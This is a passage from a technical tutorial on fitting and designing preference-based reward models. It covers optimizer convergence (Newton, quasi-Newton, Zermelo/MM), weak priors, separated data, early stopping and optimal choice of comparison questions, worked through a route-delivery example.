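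Whitening changes the steps taken to reach the estimate, but not the estimate or its standard errors. In terms of the original weights, it replaces the step η∇L with H(0)⁻¹∇L. This is a form of preconditioning, which uses a matrix to correct the direction and length of each step.

### Newton's method

Newton's method uses the current Hessian instead of the one at zero weights, so it also corrects for saturation. Each iteration has three stages:

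1. Calculate the choice probabilities, the gradient and the Hessian at the current weights.
2. Solve the linear equations H(w)p = −∇L(w) for the step p.
3. Move to w + p.

Any invertible change of features changes the weights and the steps in the same way. Near-collinearity therefore does not slow the method, apart from the effects of rounding error. On the delivery data with the uneven split in set B, three steps starting from zero bring both weights within 0.0001 of the estimate.

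A Newton step takes more computation than a gradient step because it uses the Hessian. With N answers, K trajectories per set and d features, computing the gradient takes on the order of NKd multiplications. Computing the Hessian takes on the order of NKd², and solving the equations for the step takes about d³/3 more. When answers are plentiful, a Newton step takes roughly as much computation as d gradient steps, up to a constant factor. With a few dozen features and a κ of 100, Newton's method usually needs much less computation overall than gradient descent, but with thousands of features it may not.

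A full Newton step can fail badly where the predicted choices are nearly certain. Suppose the fit to the original delivery data starts at (−2.5, −2.5) instead of zero. The predictions there are badly wrong, so the gradient is large, but the curvature along (1, 1) is only about 4. The step overshoots the estimate of about (−0.5, −0.5) and ends near (28, 28), where the predicted choices are so nearly certain that the Hessian may be numerically singular.

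Backtracking prevents this by halving the step until the loss falls by a reasonable fraction of the decrease expected from the gradient. Here four halvings are enough, and the weights move to about (−0.59, −0.59). Adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to the Hessian also keeps steps finite in very flat directions. Unlike a ridge penalty on the loss, this changes only the step, so the method still converges to the ordinary estimate if one exists.

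Fisher scoring replaces the Hessian in Newton's method with the information matrix. For single picks, the two methods take the same steps. Vojnovic and colleagues note that the R package BradleyTerry2 uses Fisher scoring, while BradleyTerryScalable and Choix use first-order updates, which each take less computation.

### Quasi-Newton methods and momentum

Quasi-Newton methods estimate the curvature from gradients. After each move s, the program records the change y in the gradient. For a quadratic loss with Hessian H, y = Hs, so the program adjusts its approximation of H to satisfy this equation for the latest move. In BFGS, the most common quasi-Newton method, the approximation stays positive definite as long as s·y is positive. This holds for a convex loss with positive curvature along the move, and a suitable line search ensures it more generally.

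With exact line searches on a quadratic loss, BFGS needs at most d iterations, which would be two in the delivery example. Storing its approximation takes d² numbers. The limited-memory version, L-BFGS, keeps only the last few pairs of s and y, often about ten, so each iteration takes little more computation than a gradient. L-BFGS is a sensible default when d is too large for Newton's method, and whitening or rescaling the features first still helps.

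Momentum is simpler and needs no matrix. In Nesterov's method, the program moves a little further in its previous direction before it calculates the next gradient. When the momentum is tuned to the curvature, each step multiplies the error by about 1 − 1/√κ instead of 1 − 1/κ. For κ = 100 this factor is 0.9, and reducing the error a thousandfold takes 88 steps, including a slower start. *Tactics for Improving Least Squares Estimation* (Heng, Zhou and Lange, 2025) uses a version that needs no estimate of κ. At iteration m it extrapolates by (m − 1)/(m + 2) times the last move, and it resets m to 1 if the loss rises.

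### A fixed bound on the curvature

Newton's method recalculates the Hessian because the choice probabilities change. Böhning and Lindsay avoided this with a matrix that is at least as large as the Hessian at every w. For K scores, *Let's Make Block Coordinate Descent Converge Faster* (2017) gives Böhning's bound as ½(I − 11ᵀ/K), where 1 is a vector of ones. For a comparison set with trajectory features, the bound is

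B = ½ Σⱼ (Φⱼ − m)(Φⱼ − m)ᵀ,

where m is the plain average of the features in the set. The proof takes any direction v and writes xⱼ = v·Φⱼ:

1. The curvature along v is the variance of x under the choice probabilities. If x ranges from a to b, this variance is at most (b − a)²/4, whatever the probabilities are.
2. The squared deviations of a and b from the plain average add up to at least (b − a)²/2, so v·Bv is at least (b − a)²/4.

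Summing B over all answers gives K/2 times the Hessian at zero weights. For a ranking, the sum includes one such matrix per stage, computed from the trajectories still unranked at that stage.

Each iteration replaces w by w − B⁻¹∇L(w). This minimizes a quadratic function that equals the loss at the current weights and is never below it elsewhere, so the loss never rises and no line search is needed. The program factors B once and reuses the result. Heng and colleagues describe this saving for multinomial regression, where weighted methods must rebuild and refactor a matrix every time the weights change. Their curvature inequality has an extra factor of ½, which would make the bound too small, but their update is correct.

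Near zero weights, each step multiplies the error by 1 − 2/K in every direction. With K = 3 this factor is 1/3, so the delivery example needs 7 steps instead of 690. With K = 9 it would need 28. Heng and colleagues also suggest doubling the length of each step, which never increases the loss when the bounding function is quadratic. The table gives the number of steps needed to reduce the error a thousandfold close to the estimate.

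| Method | Estimate near (0, 0) | Near (−0.5, −0.5) | Near (−2.5, −2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, step size 1/400 | 690 | 690 | 690 |
| Gradient descent after whitening | 1 | 7 | 670 |
| Fixed bound | 7 | 13 | 1,000 |
| Fixed bound with doubled steps | 7 | 7 | 500 |

Whitening looks better than the bound in this table, but a full whitened step can overshoot by more than the original error when sets contain more than four trajectories. This is because the curvature at other weights can be up to K/2 times its value at zero, where K is the number of trajectories in a set. Neither method helps with saturation, because each uses a fixed matrix. Newton's method with backtracking works better when choices are very predictable.

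### Free scores and the comparison graph

Vojnovic and colleagues analyse models with one free score per item. Their main results are for pairwise comparisons and use two properties of the comparison graph. The maximum degree d(M) is the largest number of comparisons involving any one item. The algebraic connectivity a(M) is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian, a matrix whose diagonal entries are the number of comparisons involving each item and whose off-diagonal entries are minus the number of comparisons between each pair. When all scores are equal, the Hessian is one quarter of the Laplacian, so its largest eigenvalue is at most d(M)/2 and its smallest nonzero eigenvalue is a(M)/4.

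Suppose all the scores lie between −ω and ω, and let c = 1/(e^(−ω) + e^ω)², the smallest possible value of p(1 − p). With step size 2/d(M), gradient descent removes at least a fraction 2c · a(M)/d(M) of the excess loss at each step. For a fixed ω, it therefore reduces the excess to ε within on the order of d(M)/a(M) · log(1/ε) steps. The constant c accounts for saturation, falling from 0.25 at ω = 0 to 0.018 at ω = 2.

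The other method in the paper is minorise-maximise, or MM, which replaces the log-likelihood by a simpler function that is never above it and maximizes that. For pairs, the simpler function splits into a separate term for each item, and the new strength of item i is

θᵢ = (wins of i) / Σⱼ [mᵢⱼ/(θᵢ + θⱼ)],

where mᵢⱼ is the number of comparisons between i and j. This is Zermelo's algorithm from 1929. Its guaranteed progress per step is smaller than that of gradient descent by the factor 1 + e^(2ω), but the number of steps still has the order d(M)/a(M) · log(1/ε).

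Vojnovic and colleagues extend both results to single picks and rankings from sets of k items. For picks, their curvature bounds lose at most a factor of e^(8ω), however large k is. For rankings, the bounds also worsen like k², which they attribute to conservative estimates of the curvature rather than to the algorithms.

### From the graph to feature covariance

Giving each item its own free score is equivalent to learning weights on indicator features, one per item. For pairs, the Laplacian is 4N times the within-set covariance of these features, where N is the number of comparisons, so weak connectivity is a form of near-collinearity. If only a few comparisons link two groups of items, the indicators for one group have the same sum for both items in most comparisons, and raising all of that group's scores together hardly changes the loss.

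For a linear reward, let X be the matrix with one row of features per trajectory. If every set has K trajectories, the Hessian at zero weights is XᵀLX/K², where L is the Laplacian of the graph that links trajectories shown together. This matrix can be poorly conditioned even when the graph is well connected. In the delivery example, the five routes form two triangles that share the standard route, and the nonzero eigenvalues of their Laplacian are proportional to 1, 3, 3 and 5. A fit with free scores therefore has a κ of 5 at equal scores and takes about 31 steps, but the fit with two features has a κ of 100.

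Conversely, if the two sets had no route in common, a(M) would be zero, but κ for the two features would still be 100. For a linear reward, designers should check the within-set covariance of the features rather than the connectivity of the graph.

### When some items have many more comparisons than others

The two algorithms can differ in speed on some graphs even though their bounds are of the same order. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (Han, Lu and Xu, 2026) derives the exact rate of Zermelo's algorithm near the estimate. When scores are equal, outcomes match their expected values, and all items update at once, this rate is 1 − λ/2, where λ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the degree-normalized Laplacian. This normalization divides each entry by the square root of the product of the two items' comparison counts. The corresponding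 rate for gradient descent is 1 − a(M)/(2d(M)).

The table applies both formulas to 100 items and a thousandfold reduction in error.

| Comparison graph | d(M)/a(M) | Gradient descent steps | Zermelo steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair compared | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| One item compared with each of the others | 99 | 1,400 | 10 |
| Items in a closed ring, neighbours compared | 507 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Items in an open line, neighbours compared | 2,027 | 28,000 | 27,000 |

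The values of d(M)/a(M) use the correct formulas for the ring and the line, which are swapped in the table by Vojnovic and colleagues. In the second row, the central item has 99 times as many comparisons as any other. Gradient descent must use a step short enough for that item, whereas Zermelo's algorithm in effect gives each item its own step size. Separate step sizes work like rescaling features to equal variance, so they do not help with the ring or the line, where the fit is slow because distant items are connected through long chains of comparisons.

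Zermelo's algorithm has a faster relative. Mark Newman rearranged the same equations in 2023 to obtain

θᵢ = Σⱼ [wᵢⱼθⱼ/(θᵢ + θⱼ)] / Σⱼ [wⱼᵢ/(θᵢ + θⱼ)],

where wᵢⱼ is the number of times i beat j. Han and colleagues prove that the order of updates matters for this version. If all items update at once, it can fail to converge, for example when the items form two groups and comparisons occur only between them. If items update one at a time and use the latest values, it always converges near the estimate. For the open line, Newman's version with such updates needs about 7,000 passes, a quarter of the number for Zermelo's algorithm with simultaneous updates.

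In their September 2026 survey, Fang and colleagues compared the three algorithms on simulated data and three real datasets. The simulation had 1,000 items, with results averaged over 100 repetitions. The real data came from men's professional tennis, contests between wild vervet monkeys, and students' answers to algebra questions, with each answer treated as a comparison between a student and a question. All fits started from equal scores, and Zermelo's and Newman's algorithms updated one item at a time. The last two columns below are calculated by applying the formulas above to the survey's graph statistics, not measured.

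| Data | Items | Comparisons | d(M)/a(M) | λ | Predicted gradient descent steps | Predicted Zermelo steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 1,000 | 16,481 | 3.4 | 0.665 | 44 | 18 |
| Tennis | 1,103 | 125,137 | 157 | 0.053 | 2,200 | 260 |
| Monkeys | 52 | 10,148 | 18 | 0.532 | 250 | 23 |
| Algebra | 886 | 676,699 | 326 | 0.359 | 4,500 | 35 |

The measurements agree with these predictions. Newman's algorithm needed the fewest passes through the data in all four settings. Zermelo's was substantially faster than gradient descent on the three real datasets, but gradient descent was fairly competitive on the simulated graphs. A sharper step size, 4 divided by the largest eigenvalue of the Laplacian, helped gradient descent, but it was still much slower on the tennis and algebra data.

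These results give little guidance for linear rewards. With features, the MM function no longer splits into one term per item, so Zermelo's update has no equally simple counterpart. The closest substitute is the fixed curvature bound. The survey's experiment also did not include Newton's method.

Dong and colleagues fit scores and covariate weights by alternately maximizing the likelihood over one group while holding the other fixed. Near the estimate, each round multiplies the error by the square of the largest correlation between the two groups in the curvature matrix. The distance and energy weights in the delivery example have a correlation of 0.98, so alternating between them would take about 170 rounds.

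### Weak priors can make the fit slower

A prior guarantees a finite estimate, but a weak one can slow the fit. Vojnovic and colleagues study Gamma priors on the strengths, with shape α and rate β. The prior becomes flatter as β approaches zero.

Adding the same constant to every score does not change the likelihood, so only the prior gives the objective curvature in that direction, in proportion to β. The bound on the number of steps becomes (1 + d(M)/β) · log(1/ε), which grows without limit as β approaches zero. At β = 0, with α = 1, the slowdown disappears because the constant no longer affects the objective, so the algorithm does not need to determine it.

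An example with two items shows that the bound has the right order. After m comparisons, the MM algorithm eventually multiplies the excess loss by (1 + 2(α − 1)/m)^(−2) at each step. With m = 100 and α − 1 = 0.01, reducing the excess loss a thousandfold takes about 17,000 steps.

In each update, the accelerated method also multiplies all n strengths by a common factor so that they sum to n(α − 1)/β. This rescaling doesn't change any choice probability, and the factor maximizes the prior density, so the step finds the exact optimum along the slow direction. The bound falls to the smaller of d(M)/a(M) and d(M)/β, times log(1/ε).

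Vojnovic and colleagues tested it on comparisons of animated images for amusement, contempt and happiness, on chess games with draws, and on full rankings of NASCAR drivers. They set α − 1 = β and stopped when no score changed by more than 0.0001. The table shows the number of iterations for connected datasets.

| Data | d(M)/a(M) | Maximum likelihood | Prior with β = 0.01 | Same prior, accelerated |
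|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, amusement | 22 | 145 | 854 | 125 |
| Images, contempt | 49 | 130 | 694 | 111 |
| Images, happiness | 17 | 216 | 1,234 | 146 |
| Chess | 76 | 121 | 122 | 117 |
| NASCAR | 38 | 11 | 695 | 11 |

With a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, the NASCAR fit took 4,029 iterations without acceleration and 22 with it. Acceleration was less necessary with stronger priors. At β = 10, the unaccelerated algorithm took 7 to 36 iterations, depending on the dataset.

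The ratio d(M)/a(M) did not predict which maximum likelihood fits would be slow. Among the image datasets, the one with the lowest ratio took the most iterations. The ratio gives only an upper bound, and the actual speed also depends on saturation, the distribution of comparisons and the starting error.

Most of the extra iterations under a weak prior probably adjust the common level of the scores, which doesn't affect any prediction. An analyst who monitored score differences could therefore stop much earlier, even without the acceleration. The chess result may be an accidental case of this, because a slow enough drift in the common level satisfies the stopping rule from the start.

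The method helped much less on disconnected data. It reduced the iterations from 572 to 509 on the full set of images compared for amusement, but increased them from 2,217 to 2,291 on the full chess data. Each connected piece of the graph has its own level that only the prior determines, and multiplying all the strengths by a common factor corrects only one combination of these levels. The choice of scale also matters. When Vojnovic and colleagues made the strengths sum to 1 instead, the algorithm did not converge at β = 10 on any of the three connected image datasets.

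### Drift on separated data

If the data are separated, so that no finite estimate exists, gradient descent never converges. Suppose again that every pick in set A is the long detour, and let s = w₁ + w₂. For large s, the loss from set A is about 300e^(−s). With step size 1/400, each step adds about 1.5e^(−s) to s, so e^s grows by about 1.5 per step. After t steps, s is close to log(1.5t). It is about 7.3 after a thousand steps and 14.2 after a million, and each tenfold increase in steps adds about 2.3.

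The excess loss falls like 1/t instead of by a constant factor per step, so the fit appears increasingly close to converging while the weights keep growing. The weights grow faster under Newton's method because the gradient and the curvature shrink together, so each step adds about 1 to s.

The ratio of the weights does approach a limit. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves that w/‖w‖ converges to the maximum-margin direction whenever some weight vector classifies the data perfectly. In reward learning, this direction is the unit vector v that maximizes the smallest v·δ over all choice differences δ. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) extends the result to large constant step sizes and shows that the part of w orthogonal to v converges.

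The weights can take very many steps to approach their limiting direction when some features vary much less than others. Suppose everyone picks the long detour in set A and the longer but flatter route in set B. The maximum-margin direction is proportional to (5.5, −4.5), so the ratio of the energy weight to the distance weight should approach −0.82. Starting from zero, the weights are about (18, −11) after a thousand steps, a ratio of −0.59. After a million steps they are about (55, −41), and the ratio is still only −0.74.

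Even the limiting ratio depends on the optimizer. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* notes that adaptive methods such as Adam, which give each weight its own step size, lead to a different direction than gradient descent does. Two programs can therefore fit the same separated data almost perfectly and produce different trade-offs between distance and energy.

### Stopping early

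Even when the estimate is finite, a program can stop before reaching it. After t steps of size η from zero weights, gradient descent has recovered the fraction 1 − (1 − ηh)^t of the estimate along a direction with curvature h. After a few steps, the fit is nearly complete along steep directions, but the weights are still close to zero along flat ones. The table shows the progress of the fit to the delivery data with the uneven split in set B.

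| Steps | Weights | Loss above its minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 80.7 |
| 1 | (−0.44, −0.43) | 1.6 |
| 4 | (−0.51, −0.49) | 0.33 |
| 10 | (−0.53, −0.47) | 0.29 |
| 100 | (−0.69, −0.31) | 0.05 |
| 690 | (−0.80, −0.20) | less than 0.000001 |

The minimum loss is 578.5. A program that stops when the loss changes by less than one part in ten thousand finishes after four steps and returns almost equal weights, although the weight on distance is four times the weight on energy at the minimum. For a much longer but flatter route with features (2, −2), these weights give a reward of −0.05 instead of −1.2. Held-out answers from the same sets would barely reveal the difference, because the loss is only 0.33 above the minimum over 600 answers.

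Early stopping has an effect similar to a ridge penalty. Stopping after 69 steps keeps half of the difference between the weights and nearly all of their sum, much like the penalty with λ = 4. Like the penalty, it can reduce the expected error when the data contain little information about a direction. In this example, the error after four steps is about 0.8 standard errors, so the full estimate is not clearly better. But a fit that starts from other weights and stops this early would keep most of the difference between those starting weights, so early stopping acts like a prior centred on the starting point.

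More data do not solve the problem. With 100 times as many answers in the same proportions, all the curvatures rise by a factor of 100 and the safe step size falls by the same factor, so the program follows the same path and stops after the same four steps. The error is unchanged, but the standard errors are a tenth as large. The error is therefore about 8 standard errors, and the reported precision is badly misleading.

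A better stopping rule uses the Newton decrement, √(∇L·H⁻¹∇L). Near the minimum, it measures the remaining distance to the estimate in standard errors, and its square is about twice the excess loss. Stopping only when it falls below 0.01 ensures that the optimization error is negligible compared with the sampling error in every direction that the data determine. The check requires one Hessian, which the analyst also needs for the standard errors, and one linear solve.

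## Choosing which trajectories to compare

Making the estimate more precise requires better data, not a faster fit. The information matrix depends on the features of the trajectories in each question, so whoever writes the questions can influence it before anyone answers.

### Two design criteria

A design can estimate the reward parameters precisely in one direction and poorly in another, so ranking designs requires a single number. D-optimal design maximizes the determinant of the information matrix, which is the product of its eigenvalues. This minimizes the volume of the confidence region, which is proportional to one over the square root of the determinant. E-optimal design maximizes the smallest eigenvalue, which minimizes the standard error in the direction estimated least precisely.

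Suppose the designer of the delivery study can divide the 600 picks between sets A and B in any way. At zero weights, each pick from set A adds 1.33 to the information along (1, 1), and each pick from set B adds 0.0133 along (1, −1). With n picks from set A, the determinant is proportional to n(600 − n), which is largest at n = 300. D-optimality therefore keeps the equal split and κ = 100. The small features in set B don't affect this split, because they only multiply the determinant by a constant. E-optimality instead equalizes the two eigenvalues, which takes about 6 picks from set A and 594 from set B.

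The table also includes the A-optimal split, which minimizes the total variance of the two weights. The last row replaces set B with set C, which contains the standard route, (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

| Design | Picks | Information along (1, 1) | Information along (1, −1) | κ | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-optimal | 300 A, 300 B | 400 | 4 | 100 | 0.253 |
| E-optimal | 6 A, 594 B | 8 | 7.9 | 1 | 0.251 |
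| Smallest total variance | 55 A, 545 B | 73 | 7.3 | 10 | 0.151 |
| New trajectories | 300 A, 300 C | 400 | 400 | 1 | 0.005 |

E-optimality doubles the information about the difference between the weights but cuts the information about their sum from 400 to 8, so the total variance hardly changes. Its low κ is a poor reason to choose it, since whitening speeds up the fit without losing information. Six answers may also be too few, because at the trial weights (−0.5, −0.5) there is a 0.09 probability that all six are the standard route, in which case no finite estimate exists.

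The new trajectories help far more than any reallocation. Set C varies distance against energy ten times as widely as set B, so each pick provides 100 times as much information. A single set can be enough if its routes do not lie on a line. For example, 600 picks among routes with features (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) give eigenvalues of 67 and 200. A designer with a limited budget should look for trajectories that vary the features separately before deciding how often to show each set.

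### Volume removal and information gain

Bayesian algorithms for choosing questions in robotics keep a probability distribution over w, update it after each answer, and then choose the next question. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, chose the question expected to remove the most volume from this distribution, and generated new trajectories for it. In a driving task, this method learned the reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not generate trajectories. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, selected questions in batches to reduce the time spent generating them.

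Let p̄ᵢ be the probability that the person picks trajectory i, averaged over the current distribution of w. Volume removal maximizes 1 − Σ p̄ᵢ², which is greatest when all K answers are equally likely. Bıyık and colleagues pointed out that K copies of the same trajectory reach this maximum, even though the person's answer would provide no information. They attribute the method's practical success to optimizers that stop at local maxima instead. The method can still produce very hard questions. For example, a robot learning which speed a person prefers between 0 and 10 metres per second may ask them to choose between 4.9 and 5.1.

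They proposed maximizing the information gain instead:

H(answer) − average over w of H(answer given w),

where H is the entropy in bits. The first term is large when the robot cannot predict the answer. The second is small when a person with known weights would answer consistently.

In the delivery example, suppose the robot considers the weights (−0.8, −0.2) and (−0.2, −0.8) equally likely. It can compare the standard route with a new route at (0.1, −0.1) or with one at (2, −2). Averaged over the two weight vectors, both answers to each question are equally likely, so volume removal rates the questions the same. In the first question, the probability of picking the new route is 0.485 under one weight vector and 0.515 under the other. The information gain is 0.0006 bits. In the second, the probabilities are 0.23 and 0.77, and the gain is 0.22 bits, over 300 times as much.

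After many answers, the distribution over w is roughly normal, and its entropy is a constant minus half the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix. Choosing each question to maximize information gain is then D-optimal design carried out one question at a time.

Bıyık and colleagues simulated 100 random reward functions on each of four robotics tasks. On all four, choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning than choosing them by volume removal. They also ran a user study with 15 participants in two simulations and 12 with a physical robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings, and in both simulations they preferred the behaviour learned from their answers to those questions.

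Greedily choosing the best next question is not guaranteed to come close to the best possible sequence when questions depend on earlier answers. The 2019 paper claims this guarantee because information gain has diminishing returns, but *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), a dissertation that develops the same methods, acknowledges that it does not hold in this setting. The same gap affects a stopping rule in both works, which ends the session when no question's information gain exceeds its cost. The 2019 proof covers only sequences of questions fixed in advance. One answer can make another question more informative than before, so the rule can stop too early.

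### Optimal designs for ranked lists

Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, applied D-optimal design to a fixed collection of comparison sets. Their algorithm, Dope, has four steps:

1. Calculate the feature differences z for all pairs in each candidate set.
2. Find the probabilities π for the sets that maximize log det V, where V is the sum of πᵢzzᵀ over every pair in every set i.
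3. Draw sets at random with these probabilities and ask people to rank them.
4. Fit the Plackett-Luce model by maximum likelihood.

The objective in step 2 is concave, so standard software can maximize it. Some optimal solution uses at most d(d+1)/2 different sets, however many candidates there are.

Dope also minimizes the worst prediction error among the candidate sets, as measured by the score gᵢ = Σ z·V⁻¹z, summed over the pairs in set i. At equal rewards, this score is proportional to the total variance of the set's estimated reward gaps. The average score, weighted by π, is always trace(V⁻¹V) = d, so the largest score is at least d under any design. The score is also the derivative of log det V with respect to πᵢ. If a set's score were above d, moving probability to that set would increase the determinant, so no score exceeds d at the maximum. In the delivery example, both sets score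 2 under the equal split, while under the E-optimal split set A scores 100 and set B scores 1. D-optimality is therefore better for predicting choices like those in the candidate sets, but it can still leave a weak direction poorly estimated.

Uniform sampling can do much worse when an important comparison is rare. In an example from Mukherjee and colleagues, only one of L lists contains information about a particular feature, and the other lists are identical to one another. With 400 lists and 4,000 questions, uniform sampling selects the informative list only ten times on average, while the D-optimal design assigns it half of the questions.

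In experiments, Dope needed 60 questions to match what the best competing methods achieved with 100 on a synthetic problem with 36 features. On 2,000 questions from Nectar, a dataset of language-model answers, it needed 150 instead of 500. On 2,000 questions from an Anthropic preference dataset, it needed 300 instead of 1,000. A Plackett-Luce model with known weights generated all the rankings, so the experiments show what the design achieves when the choice model is correct.

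The number of candidate sets becomes a problem when the designer may combine trajectories freely. With 100 trajectories there are about 17 trillion sets of ten. Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, adapted the Frank-Wolfe method, which improves the design by adding one set at a time:

1. Calculate z·V⁻¹z for every pair of trajectories and store the results.
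2. Draw R candidate sets at random and add up the stored values to obtain each set's score.
3. Select the set with the highest score.
4. Shift a fraction α of the total probability to that set, choosing α to maximize the determinant.
5. Update V⁻¹ and repeat.

For example, suppose the delivery design starts with 90% of the questions on set A. The scores are then 1.1 for set A and 10 for set B. The best α is 0.44, which reaches the equal split in a single step.

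The proven bound on the number of steps is proportional to the number of possible sets divided by R. With R = 100,000 and 17 trillion sets, this ratio is 170 million, so the guarantee is useless in practice. The proof assumes that a step makes progress only if the random sample contains the best set, but a good set is usually enough. On a problem with 161,700 sets of three, about 100 steps were enough and took less than three minutes. With real rankings of 100 answers to a question, the method ordered the answers more accurately than uniform sampling did for every set size tested.

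### M-AUPO and the benefit of larger sets

Dope fixes its design in advance and uses sets of a given size. In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, Lee, Yi and Oh (2025) let the algorithm choose, after each answer, which trajectories to compare next and how many. In each round of their method, M-AUPO, a context such as a prompt arrives at random, and the algorithm chooses up to K alternatives for a person to rank.

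In the version that splits rankings into pairs, the uncertainty of a pair is p(1 − p) · z·H⁻¹z, where H is the information collected so far. A set's score is the total uncertainty of its pairs divided by the number of trajectories in the set. M-AUPO starts with the most uncertain pair and keeps adding the trajectory that raises the score most. It stops when the set has K trajectories or when every addition would lower the score. A trajectory can be added if its total uncertainty against the current members is at least the current score, so near-duplicates of trajectories already in the set contribute little. After each ranking, the algorithm updates the weights with a few gradient-like steps instead of refitting them to all the data.

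After T rounds, the algorithm chooses the alternative with the highest estimated reward. If every set has K members, the main term in the upper bound on the expected loss of reward is proportional to d/√(KT), ignoring logarithms. This term halves if sets of eight replace pairs, or if the number of rounds quadruples. The best possible loss is at least of order d/(K√T), a factor of √K below the upper bound. Since the information in a ranking grows roughly in proportion to K, the upper bound probably has the right rate.

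The main term also does not depend exponentially on B, the maximum allowed norm of the weights. The argument is similar to the one for bandits, but the algorithm needs no separate exploration phase.

The exponential reappears in a second term, which is proportional to d²e^(6B)/T with split rankings and K⁴ times larger with the full likelihood. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with d = 5, K = 5 and B = 1, the main term dominates only after about 20 million rounds with split rankings and 8 trillion with the full likelihood. Larger sets helped much sooner in simulations. With five features and 100 alternatives, accuracy after 200 rounds improved as K rose from 2 to 10.

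| Experiment | Loss with uniformly random sets | Loss with M-AUPO |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, K = 5, full likelihood | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Simulation, K = 5, split rankings | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Web search answers (TREC-DL), K = 3 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Language-model answers (Nectar), K = 3 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

Random sets of the same size are the fairest baseline, because one of the other two methods uses only pairs and the second does not share information between contexts. The advantage on the last two datasets is modest, about a fifth to a quarter of the loss. A separate reward model generated the rankings for those datasets, so these experiments did not involve human answers either.

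The improvement from larger K depends on asking people for rankings. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) finds that, in models with one free score per item, larger sets do not improve the rate of learning over pairs if people report only the winner. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Saha and Gopalan, 2018) shows that asking for a ranking of the top m items reduces the minimum number of questions needed to find a near-best item by a factor of m.

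### The best design depends on the unknown weights

The information matrix depends on the choice probabilities, and therefore on the weights the designer is trying to learn. In the delivery example, the E-optimal design gives set A 6 of the 600 picks at zero weights, 9 at (−0.5, −0.5), and, because of saturation, nearly 300 at (−2.5, −2.5). A designer who assumed zero weights when the true weights were (−2.5, −2.5) would ask about set A only six times and, with probability 0.96, see the standard route chosen every time.

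The D-optimal split stays equal in all three cases, but only because each set informs a single direction. In general it changes too. Mukherjee and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing the choice probabilities with a lower bound that does not depend on the weights. This gives the same design as assuming equal rewards. They also tried adapting the design to the answers and found no benefit for pairs, though their assumptions limit every reward gap to 2, so saturation was never severe.

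When preferences may be strong, it is safer to start with a small pilot, fit the weights and design the remaining questions around the fitted weights. Demonstrations can serve as the pilot. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* reports simulations in which one demonstration followed by 10 pairwise questions was as accurate as 30 questions alone in a driving task, 35 in a lunar-landing game and 20 in a robot reaching task. In the reaching task, however, where good demonstrations are harder to give, three demonstrations led to worse results than one.

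### Near-ties

Two trajectories can nearly tie because they are almost identical or because their advantages and disadvantages cancel. Near-ties are most useful when the trajectories differ a lot but the differences cancel. For example, if distance and energy have equal weights, routes that differ from the standard route by (0.1, −0.1) and (2, −2) in these features both tie with it. Comparing the second route with the standard one provides 400 times as much information about the difference between the weights, because information grows with the square of the feature difference.

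A comparison with a clear favorite can be both easier to answer and more informative than a tie between similar trajectories. Suppose two trajectories differ in one feature and the designer can choose the size of the difference, z. The information p(1 − p)z² is greatest when the reward gap is about 2.4, where people pick the better trajectory 92% of the time. Much larger gaps bring back saturation and make the fit fragile. If the observed share of people who pick the better trajectory rises from 99% to 99.9%, the estimated gap grows by 2.3, while an equal rise from 50% changes it by only 0.04. Katkuri and colleagues cite a proof by Xu and Kankanhalli that rankings are less sensitive to this problem than pairs, although neither is immune.

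The logit model allows for random answers to close questions, but it assumes that the noise is the same size for easy and hard questions. If close questions tire or confuse people, the formulas overstate the value of asking them. Participants in one robot study in the dissertation complained that some questions were hard to understand and that each took about 45 seconds to generate.

An "about equal" option lets people report a tie. Bıyık and colleagues model it with a threshold for the smallest difference a person notices. With their threshold, two equally good trajectories receive this answer 46% of the time. In their simulations, the option reduced wrong answers and sped up learning with both volume removal and information gain.

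### Feasible and imagined trajectories

A designer can only compare trajectories that the robot can produce. In a flat town, for example, set C does not exist because none of the longer routes saves energy, so neither a better criterion nor a better search can separate the two weights. Simulators can widen the range of behaviour, but for a medical treatment or a public policy, even simulated trajectories may be expensive.

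*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, from September 2026, removes this restriction by asking about trajectories that nobody has produced. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, propose a small set of features and a plausible range for each. The algorithm then creates imagined trajectories by drawing each feature's total uniformly from its range. It makes many such draws and selects the pair whose comparison has the most uncertain outcome under the current fit. The two trajectories may differ in at most two features, which should make them easier to compare.

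Because the draws are independent, the features are uncorrelated before the selection step. If distance and energy each ranged from −2 to 2, 600 random pairs of imagined routes would, at zero weights, provide information of 400 in every direction. This equals the information the original design provides in its strong direction and is 100 times what it provides in its weak direction.

The experiments covered pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and traffic control, and measured the rank correlation between the learned and true rewards on 500 real trajectories. When a language model labelled the pairs from a realistic written description of the goals, the correlation for one insulin reward was 0.85, compared with 0.27 when a language model wrote the reward function directly. For one traffic reward, the method's correlation was close to zero, compared with 0.27 for the directly written function.

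In separate tests with labels based on the true reward, learning from imagined pairs took no more answers than learning from real ones. However, the methods that used real pairs also selected them at random and fitted neural networks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of imagined trajectories. The true reward also cannot score an imagined trajectory directly, so the labels came from a substitute fitted to the same 500 trajectories later used as the test, which may have inflated the results.

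No people answered questions in these experiments, and the paper leaves open whether stakeholders can reason about impossible trajectories. For example, a person asked about a route through a flat town that is two units longer but uses two units less energy may reject the premise. They may instead imagine a slower robot and judge its speed, which is not one of the features.

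## What the fit means when the choice model is wrong

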